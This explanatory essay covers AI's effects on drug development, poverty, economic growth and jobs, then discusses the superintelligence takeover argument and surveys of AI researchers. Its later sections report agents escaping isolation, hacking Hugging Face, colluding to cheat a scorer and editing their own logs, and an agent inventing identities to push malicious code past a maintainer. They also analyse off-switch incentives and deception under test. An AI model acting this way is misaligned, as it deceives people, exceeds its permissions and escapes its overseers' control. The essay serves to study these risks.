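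A more effective drug can be tested on fewer patients. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about 16 ÷ *d*² patients in each, where *d* is the drug's average benefit divided by the usual spread in results between patients. A weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a strong one with a *d* of 0.8 needs about 25.

But a trial also has to look for harm. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 1,000, researchers need to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, however well the drug works. Some benefits also take years to appear. The COVID vaccine trials got quick answers because new infections appeared in the placebo group every week. To test whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's, researchers have to give it to healthy people and wait years to see how many develop the disease.

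Amodei sees this problem for drugs against ageing and hopes for better biomarkers, which are measurements that change early and stand in for the outcome. Reliable biomarkers would help enormously, but biomarkers can mislead. Several Alzheimer's drugs cleared amyloid, the protein that builds up in patients' brains, without doing much to slow the patients' decline.

The formula also leaves out how many drugs arrive. A drug that enters trials sometimes has only a 10% chance of success, according to Fortune (2025). If better design raised that to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new medicines, although none would arrive sooner. Running more trials at once would also produce more medicines, if there were enough patients and clinics. The number of successes may matter more to the next generation than the 8.4 years, which matter most to people who are ill today.

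Evidence on success rates is limited. Jayatunga and colleagues, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (2024), found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I, which mostly tests safety, a better rate than the industry's usual record. In Phase II, which tests whether acting on the drug's target helps patients, about 40% passed, much the same as for other drugs, though very few molecules had got that far. So AI may already be designing safer molecules without yet being better at choosing their targets.

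### Rentosertib

Trials are now testing rentosertib, a drug for which Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. It blocks a protein called TNIK and is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs gradually scar for no known reason.

The Phase IIa trial had 71 patients, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, and side effects were about as common on placebo as on the drug. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. MedPath reports that over 12 weeks it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 in those on placebo.

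Any improvement is striking in a disease where lungs normally get worse. But the 71 patients were split between placebo and three dosing schedules, which left about 18 in each group. In groups that small, a few patients who happen to do well can raise the average a lot, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts for years.

Insilico started a Phase III trial of its AI-designed drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) in July 2026. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* had reported that the company would skip Phase IIb in China, the stage that would normally check the result and the dose in more patients. This saves time if the early result is right, but if it is wrong, the company will find out in a larger and more expensive trial. In Proffitt (2026), *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, chief executive Alex Zhavoronkov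 says the drug will be the first of its kind "if we outperform the standard of care".

Chung (2026), in *AI-designed Drug Rentosertib Advances Into Phase III Trial for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, calls rentosertib "one of the most advanced" AI-originated drugs. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from a computational design programme, is further along. The drug maker Takeda reported successful Phase III results for it in late 2025. That programme relied heavily on simulating the physics of molecules, so whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered depends on how broadly you use the term. Chemists already knew that zasocitinib's target was promising, so a success for rentosertib would be better evidence that AI can choose targets.

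### Who found the enzyme?

In September 2026 a dispute broke out over a much earlier stage of research. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA, from viruses that infect bacteria. Their genes are next to an unusual series of repeated sequences, a little like the repeats that first drew biologists' attention to CRISPR.

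According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, about 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a large DNA database. They picked out 3,500 reverse transcriptases and narrowed them down to the 20 most interesting. One agent found the repeats and filed a report for the scientists. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced person weeks to months.

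A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He had shared drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished manuscript with Claude while using it for work. Another scientist, Seth Shipman, confirmed that he and others in the field had known about the enzymes for years.

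Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team couldn't read them. Mestre says he can't show that anyone took his work. He now thinks it more likely that the company's scientists knew more, and guided the work more, than the word "autonomous" suggests. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claimed only to have recognised the repeats beside it as part of a new system. Mestre says his team had also spotted the repeats, more than a year before.

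Anthropic's report didn't include the exact prompts or a record of what the agents did, so outsiders can't settle this. On current evidence, the claim that the agents were first looks wrong, and there is no proof that the result was stolen. The agents may have found the pattern without help from Mestre's work, and a machine that independently repeats in 21 hours what experts had found would still be very useful.

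Either way, nobody yet knows what the enzymes do. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge". Yuval Elani of Imperial College London pointed out that much of that work must be done by hand, and that laboratory robots are far worse than a good student at fiddly one-off experiments. A find like this one shortens the first part of the discovery time in the drug formula. CRISPR took 25 years to go from a curiosity to a gene-editing tool. Cleverer biologists might have got there sooner, as Amodei believes, but someone would still have had to do the experiments.

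### How much money would end extreme poverty?

A cure that works in a trial can still fail to reach most of the people who need it. Amodei says he is less confident that machines will reduce inequality than that they will invent things, because economies depend so much on human decisions and because corruption and poverty worsen each other. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI arriving.

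He is most hopeful about treatments that are easy to hand out. A one-time malaria vaccine would be much easier for a weak health service to provide than drugs needed for every infection. Scientists might also alter mosquitoes so that they can't carry malaria, which would take a few central decisions instead of millions of clinic visits. Smallpox is an encouraging precedent because health workers wiped it out in the 1970s, in poor countries as well as rich ones.

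Income is a different problem. In June 2025 the World Bank set its line for extreme poverty at $3.00 a day, in dollars adjusted for what they buy in each country, and estimated that about 808 million people were living below it. The amount needed to lift all of them to the line is

people × average shortfall × 365

As an illustration, if the 808 million people in poverty were short by an average of $1 a day, the gap would be about $295 billion a year. The world produces more than $150 trillion a year in the same kind of dollars, so the gap would be less than 0.2% of output.

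The real cost would be higher, because no government can find every poor person and hand over exactly what they lack. If only one dollar in three reached someone below the line, the cost would be about $885 billion, still under 0.6% of output. The world already produces enough to end poverty at this very low line. People remain below it because nobody gets the money to them each year, and corrupt officials or war often stand in the way. A machine that doubled world output would not by itself get the money to them.

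Existing AI has helped a little with distributing aid. During the pandemic, Togo's government sent cash to poor people through their mobile phones. Aiken and colleagues, in *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (2022), tested a method that used satellite images and patterns of phone use to estimate who was poor. It missed 4 to 21% fewer eligible people than the government's alternative of choosing recipients by area. It would have done worse than a full register of households, which Togo didn't have. It also couldn't find people without phones, and the programme still depended on someone deciding to fund it.

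Historically, economic growth has lifted more people out of poverty than redistribution has. Hundreds of millions of people in China escaped poverty because they and their neighbours began to produce more. The world may produce enough in total, but Malawi produces far too little, and local growth doesn't depend on the generosity of foreigners. If AI can bring about that kind of growth, there is a stronger case for hoping it will reduce poverty.

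### Growth of 1% in ten years, or 30% in one

Amodei's "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 per person, 20% a year gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is roughly $13,000, so catching up would take about ten years, or longer if the population keeps growing. Several East Asian economies grew about 10% a year for long periods in the late twentieth century, but no whole continent has sustained 20%.

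Economists' estimates of AI's economic effect vary widely. One of the lowest, for the United States, comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics. He took the share of work that AI could affect, about 20%, and multiplied it by the share of that work where using AI would be profitable within ten years, about 23%, to get 4.6% of all work. He estimated that AI would cut costs on those tasks by about 14.4%, so productivity would rise by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66%, over the whole decade. Including the extra investment this would encourage, he estimated that output would rise by around 1%.

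Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), examined the case that AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, to around 30% a year. At that rate an economy would be nearly 14 times as large after a decade. They thought this plausible if AI could replace human labour in all kinds of work, but did not think anyone should be confident of it.

The two estimates differ mainly in the assumed share of human work that machines take over. In Acemoglu's calculation, machines do a small share of existing tasks a bit more cheaply. He left out big changes to science because he thought they were unlikely to matter much within ten years. In the high-growth case, machines do almost everything, including research. Normally a country that doubles its machines doesn't double its output, because it still has the same number of workers. If machines are also the workers, the country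 can double both, and then use the extra output to build more machines.

Acemoglu based his inputs on what AI systems could do around 2023, so they now look low. But raising them within his method still gives a figure far below 30%. If AI could affect half of all work and using it were profitable in half of those cases, the gain at the same cost saving would be 3.6% over ten years. To expect explosive growth, you have to believe that machines will do nearly all the work and also speed up invention.

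The best objection to predictions of explosive economic growth is that the steps machines can't speed up would limit it, as they limit drug development. If machines make two-thirds of a process almost instant and people still have to do the rest at their old speed, the process becomes about three times as fast and then stops improving. Building permits, surgery and the need for trust between business partners could all slow growth the way clinical trials slow new drugs. It is unclear whether people will always have to do such tasks or machines will gradually take them over, and economic models have to assume an answer.

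### What has happened to jobs so far

Most people get their income from work, so machines that raise output by replacing workers could make some of those workers poorer. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), report that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. Their earlier study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used records from a large payroll company and found a gap of 13%. Employment among older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. One explanation is that AI can replace a beginner's textbook knowledge more easily than the skills experienced workers have gained through years of practice.

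Humlum and Vestergaard reached a more reassuring result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including teachers, accountants and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Many workers used chatbots and said this saved them time. On average, though, chatbots had not changed their earnings or hours, and the data were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 1%.

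The two results could both be right, because an average over all workers can hide a loss among the youngest, and the Danish records stop in 2024, before more capable systems came out. The American gap could also have other causes. For example, technology firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped recruiting. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to account for this in 2025 by comparing workers within the same firm, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but it does not seem to have caused mass unemployment.

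Neither study has much bearing on the 808 million people below the World Bank's poverty line, few of whom have office jobs that a chatbot can do. Amodei briefly mentions a slower danger that they face. Countries such as South Korea grew rich partly by using cheap labour to make exports. If machines can do that work for less than the lowest wage in the world, the poorest countries may get better medicines but lose their best-tested way to earn the money for them.

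## How could superintelligent machines cause a catastrophe?

Forecasts of explosive growth assume machines that do nearly all human work, including research. The argument that machines could take over starts with the same machines, and adds claims about what they would aim for and whether people could stop them:

1. People can build machines far more capable than themselves.
2. High capability does not guarantee good goals.
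3. Most goals give a machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Developers may fail to detect or correct a wrong goal.
5. A machine much more capable than people could then prevail over them, partly by persuading and deceiving them.

Versions of this argument appear in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom treats a takeover as a serious danger that careful preparation might prevent. Russell thinks developers could avoid it by designing machines differently. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die.

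A "goal" here is an outcome that a machine's behaviour steers towards even when obstacles appear. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, although it doesn't feel upset when it loses. So the argument doesn't assume that machines are conscious or malicious. Engineers who flood a valley to make a reservoir kill the beetles that live there without bearing them any malice.

The conclusion is less certain than any single premise. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five about a 33% chance of being true together. At 50% each, the figure is about 3%. Fairly small disagreements about the premises can therefore lead to large disagreements about the danger.

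### Machines that speed up their own progress

No known physical law rules out machines far more capable than people, so the dispute is mostly about what "far more capable" means for a mind as a whole. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing. But they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI, since tools are part of what makes humans capable.

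A person with a chess program plays as well as the program but, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit, can hardly do better than copy its moves. The person matches the machine only while the machine cooperates, and the rest of the takeover argument is about machines that don't cooperate.

Good's intelligence explosion would happen only if machines got better at research faster than the research got harder. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add that progress may also be limited by things better software can't supply, such as chips for experiments. They worked out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and chips stayed the same. The answer depends on how strongly better AI speeds up the search for further improvements.

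They calculated the necessary strength from recent experience. Each year, developers have needed about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach a given level of ability, and they have roughly tripled their research effort each year to achieve this. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. For AI to supply the extra effort on its own, a 7-point improvement would have to triple research productivity, which is about 15% per point, continuously compounded.

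Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain in productivity is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower.

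But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the gain is rising. If, for illustration, the whole fourfold increase came from the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain for each of those 8 would be about 19%, which is above the threshold. The calculation is decent evidence that acceleration was not self-sustaining on average over that period, but weak evidence about 2027.

An acceleration could also be brief or lopsided. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. AI systems might become superb at improving AI software, where a computer can quickly check the result, without improving nearly as much at politics or running a company. Such a system wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but it might still be dangerous, because it could also become superb at breaking into computers, another task with quick feedback.

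The takeover argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since steady progress could also produce machines far more capable than people. Slower progress would give developers more chances to find a wrong goal in a weaker machine.

### Bostrom's paperclips

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligence that makes as many paperclips as possible. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals, and a machine could have that skill without having any particular goal.

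A superintelligence could understand human values without acting on them, just as a con artist can understand trust and still abuse it. One objection is that a superintelligence would be better than people at moral philosophy too, so it would realize that a universe full of paperclips is pointless. People do sometimes change their aims after thinking about them. But a machine might predict exactly why people would find its goal absurd and still pursue it, because the prediction wouldn't change the goal.

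This only makes bad goals possible. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they are likely because of how developers train modern AI systems. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, without writing in its goals, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who liked sweet, energy-rich food, yet people later invented sweeteners that contain no energy.

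The comparison with evolution illustrates well how a system's goals can differ from what the process that produced it selected for. But AI developers, unlike evolution, can test a system and retrain it. Language models also learn from vast amounts of human writing, so their goals may be much less alien than making paperclips. How much this helps is one of the main disagreements between people who expect a takeover and people who don't.

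### The robot that fetches the coffee

Russell's example for the third premise is a robot whose owner sends it for coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stay on, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Money, computing power and information are also useful for almost any goal.

Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of getting the coffee if it stays on, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. By disabling the switch unnoticed, it could raise this to 90%. But if people would notice the attempt 15% of the time and scrap the robot, its chance would fall to 0.85 × 0.9, or 76.5%, and it would do better to leave the switch alone. If they would notice only 2% of the time, disabling the switch would raise its chance to 88.2%.

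A sceptic can reply that "most goals" covers every goal a machine could have, while developers choose from a much smaller and more sensible set. They might build a robot that never touches its off switch, which may well work if its job is to fetch coffee. It's harder for a system told to maximise a company's profits for ten years, because almost everything it might do affects how much power it has, and no list of prohibitions will cover all those actions.

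Russell's solution is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of helping its owner by 10 units and a 40% chance of harming her by 10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 units on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets her decide, and she stops the plan only if it would harm her, the average is 0.6 × 10, or 6 units. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working. The calculation assumes that she judges the plan correctly and that the robot aims at what she wants. If the robot is already certain that its plan is good, it gains nothing by letting her decide.

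### Good behaviour under test

The coffee robot also illustrates the fourth premise. As long as people would probably catch it tampering with its off switch, the robot does best by leaving the switch alone, so they learn very little about its goal from its good behavior. Bostrom calls the later change in behavior, once the machine is strong enough to stop pretending, a "treacherous turn".

Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary caution deals with most of this. If someone asks a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it tries to steal them, people will switch it off and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory. They regard deliberate deception as an engineering problem too. Developers can examine the inside of a system and use other AI systems to look for signs of lying.

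Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers will be able to practise only on machines too weak to take over. The first machine that could take over will also be the first real test of whether the developers' methods work on such a machine, and if the methods fail, there will be no second attempt. This is a serious reply if capability jumps, but if it rises in small steps, developers should be able to learn from earlier failures in machines that can do some damage but can't take over.

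### How a machine could win

Bostrom listed the abilities that would matter most in a conflict, including strategy, hacking, research, making money and influencing people. A machine with all of these could start with only an internet connection, earn money, and hire people who didn't know who was employing them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know the details. They compare people to a beginner at chess, who can't predict a top program's moves but can predict that it will win.

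It is easier to predict that an expert will beat a beginner at chess than that a superintelligent machine would defeat humanity. In chess, both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and the beginner can't get outside help. In the real world, a machine would need laboratories, materials and time to make a new weapon. People who fear a takeover reply that the machine could get humans to do the work in their own laboratories.

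AI systems have already persuaded people more effectively than professional canvassers in text chats, but participants in that experiment risked at most a £1 bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at getting anyone to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, a machine may not need that kind of persuasion, because a laboratory technician who is paid well to fill what looks like an ordinary order isn't knowingly acting against her own interests.

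### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the takeover argument with a different view of how technology changes the world, rather than a point-by-point refutation. On their view, the argument leaves out most of what matters. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect AI to be important.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing an AI method from turning it into products, and both from people using those products. Inventions can come quickly, but product development and adoption usually take decades. Factories got little benefit from electric power for nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened, until their owners rearranged them around production lines. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

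Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. One American company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor still deciding whether to prescribe them. Failures like this make hospitals careful, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution wherever mistakes could do serious harm.

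Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Bostrom mainly about power. They argue that a capable machine becomes dangerous only if it also gains the power to change the world. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could stop a very capable machine from gaining that power, so they concentrate on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on denying it the power, which engineers already know many ways to do, such as giving each program only the access it needs, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and stopping it automatically when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of many people's jobs.

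They think companies will mostly want this control, because unreliable machines are bad for business. Waymo, a cautious self-driving car firm, has done much better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulators can deal with cases where markets fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research may show the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The true chance was either zero or 100%, and better measurements would settle which. Nuclear war is different, because no amount of further observation will reveal whether it is going to happen.

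*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. Of these two protections, slow adoption looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from deploying it, not from developing it, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. But AI companies use their own newest systems before any hospital does, and in the summer of 2026 the most worrying behaviour came from systems that researchers were still testing.

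### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

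OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days at the company in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents, copies of a model that each work on a task alone. The agents were supposed to be separate, but they set up a message board and used it to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack.

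Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the test, although at first they seemed to be attacking to get them. They had read a research paper about the test and wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check for cheating and fail them. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

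Some experts blamed a badly built test environment. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that in a sense the AI only did what OpenAI told it to, since the instructions presumably didn't mention leaving other companies alone. It still counts the incident as a misaligned AI going rogue. That seems right, because the takeover argument was always about a machine that pursues a narrow goal in ways nobody intended, and a better test environment would have stopped the agents without changing what they were trying to do.

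The incident is good evidence for the second premise and fairly good evidence for the third. Some agents joined to get login details or shared computing infrastructure, which are useful for many goals. However, some deliberately ended their own runs to collect information for the others. A machine that pursues survival only as a means to a goal will shut down when that serves the goal better, so its willingness to shut down doesn't prove that it is safe.

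The fourth premise gets the most support. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, mostly without success. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none did. Greenblatt writes, however, that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

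The investigators could read the agents' reasoning because the models wrote it out in words. That's an enormous advantage, and developers may not have it with every future system. They also used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help them analyse the transcripts, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no lab has a robust solution to these problems. (He was quoted by Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

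Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went further on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident "a major warning shot" and judging it more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She worries that agents could set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company and then draw in later, more capable models. OpenAI's own report gives this worry some support, because it describes agents gaining full administrator access to a research cluster between 13 and 19 July, mostly after the period the outside investigators examined.

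"More than halfway" is a judgement, though, and much of what remains may be the hard part. Most of these agents were trying to do well on a test, so they had no obvious reason to keep power once the test was over. They also did not have to defeat people who knew about them and were trying to stop them.

Another common answer to the fifth premise is that people will also have powerful AI on their side. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, argues that the July attack tested this idea, which "came up short". But Astral Codex Ten points out that Hugging Face used a different AI model to work out what was happening. One attack on one company can't show who would win a larger contest.

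### The maintainer who said no

A second case from the same month involved social skill more directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

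In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. It has found no resulting real-world harm.

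Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it had a hard task, kept looking for ways to complete it, and found some that involved lying to people. This is close to what Bostrom and Russell predicted from general principles, and it is better evidence about whether machines will deceive humans than the attack on Hugging Face.

But the conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although in others it behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI can't say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. The 19 actions also weren't independent, since most came from one long effort and later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind. They are a poor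 guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point out that ordinary precautions worked. A person reviewed the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a safe, isolated environment. AISI was less comfortable. It noted that in several cases the precautions only narrowly worked and depended on someone being alert.

None of these agents was a superintelligence, and their behaviour doesn't show what a superintelligence would want. A more capable system might cheat less because it better understood what its users intended, or it might cheat just as much and be far better at persuading the maintainer. The incidents make it harder to dismiss the middle of the takeover argument, that machines could have wrong goals that developers miss, but they are much weaker evidence that a machine could defeat humanity.

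### When the machine obeys

People could also use AI to cause a catastrophe deliberately. A terrorist group might use it to design a pathogen, or a government might use it to control an entire population. Alignment wouldn't prevent this, since the machine would be doing what its user intended. This scenario requires a capable machine and someone who wants to do harm, but no assumptions about the machine's own goals.

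AI could make attacks with deadly viruses more likely by giving more people the ability to carry them out. Suppose one person in ten million would release such a virus if they could. If only 10,000 specialists had the necessary skills, the expected number of attackers among them would be 0.001. If AI gave 100 million people the same ability, the expected number would be 10.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this will always be a weak defence. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketing department or a fraudster. They would rely mainly on defences closer to the harm, such as better filters for fraudulent email and stricter checks on people who buy materials for biological work. AI can also help with defence. Google, for example, uses language models to find flaws in open-source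 software so that people can fix them before attackers find them.

This is convincing for software, where a fix can reach millions of computers in a day. It's less reassuring for a new virus, which could spread around the world in weeks, when even the COVID vaccines took most of a year.

### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower scenario in which nobody attacks anyone. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines take over those roles, governments and companies lose that reason to serve people. The problem is already partly visible in some oil-rich countries, because a government funded by oil can ignore its citizens more easily than one funded by their taxes.

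People could hand over control to machines gradually, through steps that each look sensible. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because a competitor does, and later lets it set prices and hire staff. Managers who insist on checking each decision are slower and lose business. After some decades people might still vote and own shares, but they would no longer understand the decisions that shape their economy, and they couldn't switch off the machines without wrecking it.

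Narayanan and Kapoor take gradual harms such as inequality and the erosion of democracy more seriously than a takeover, although they doubt that such harms would threaten humanity's existence. They also expect market forces to keep people in charge, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes. That holds while people can catch the mistakes, but once a machine makes fewer errors than its supervisors, the same market will reward companies that stop supervising it. They partly concede this when they write that if a person has to approve every decision, either the approval becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins out.

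A gradual loss would at least give voters years to pass laws to stop it, such as ones that require human judges or limit what companies may hand over to machines. But every machine involved might be doing exactly what its owner had asked, so there might never be an incident like the one in July to prompt voters to act.

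## What do researchers and forecasters expect?

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. In a survey published in September 2026, about a quarter of respondents put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 1% or less, while another quarter put it at 25% or more.

The survey is the fourth by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts presents the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the method and main findings in its report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

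### Who answered

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI research venues. About 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses.

The respondents answered in December 2024, before most of the systems described earlier existed and long before the break-in at Hugging Face. The sample also probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. This could matter a lot for questions about speed. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff.

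Nine out of ten people didn't reply, so frightened researchers may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses this concern for the 2023 edition, which had a 15% response rate. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents got $50. Those who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of catastrophe, 5%, as everyone else, which is good evidence that a committed minority didn't produce the result.

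Self-selection can greatly skew survey results when nobody guards against it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average answer of 50.5% to almost the same question before the event began. The researchers' average in 2023 was 16.2%.

### When machines could do everything

AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is a more demanding standard than AGI. Respondents estimate when the chance of reaching it will be 50%.

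| Answers from | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Years away | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 10% |

The predicted date hardly changed in six years, then moved 17 years closer in the next two. ChatGPT's release between the 2022 and 2023 surveys probably explains much of the shift, although AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two venues to six in 2023.

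The answers to a second question give reason to doubt all these dates. AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the 50% date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be close to the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. According to Portfolio, the surveyors don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may partly explain it. Perhaps people asked about "tasks" think of puzzles and programs, while people asked about "occupations" think of nurses and plumbers.

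The researchers gave two answers, and 2042 is only one of them. The trend towards earlier dates is better evidence than either date, because AI Impacts has asked almost the same questions in each survey.

### Hope and fear in the same person

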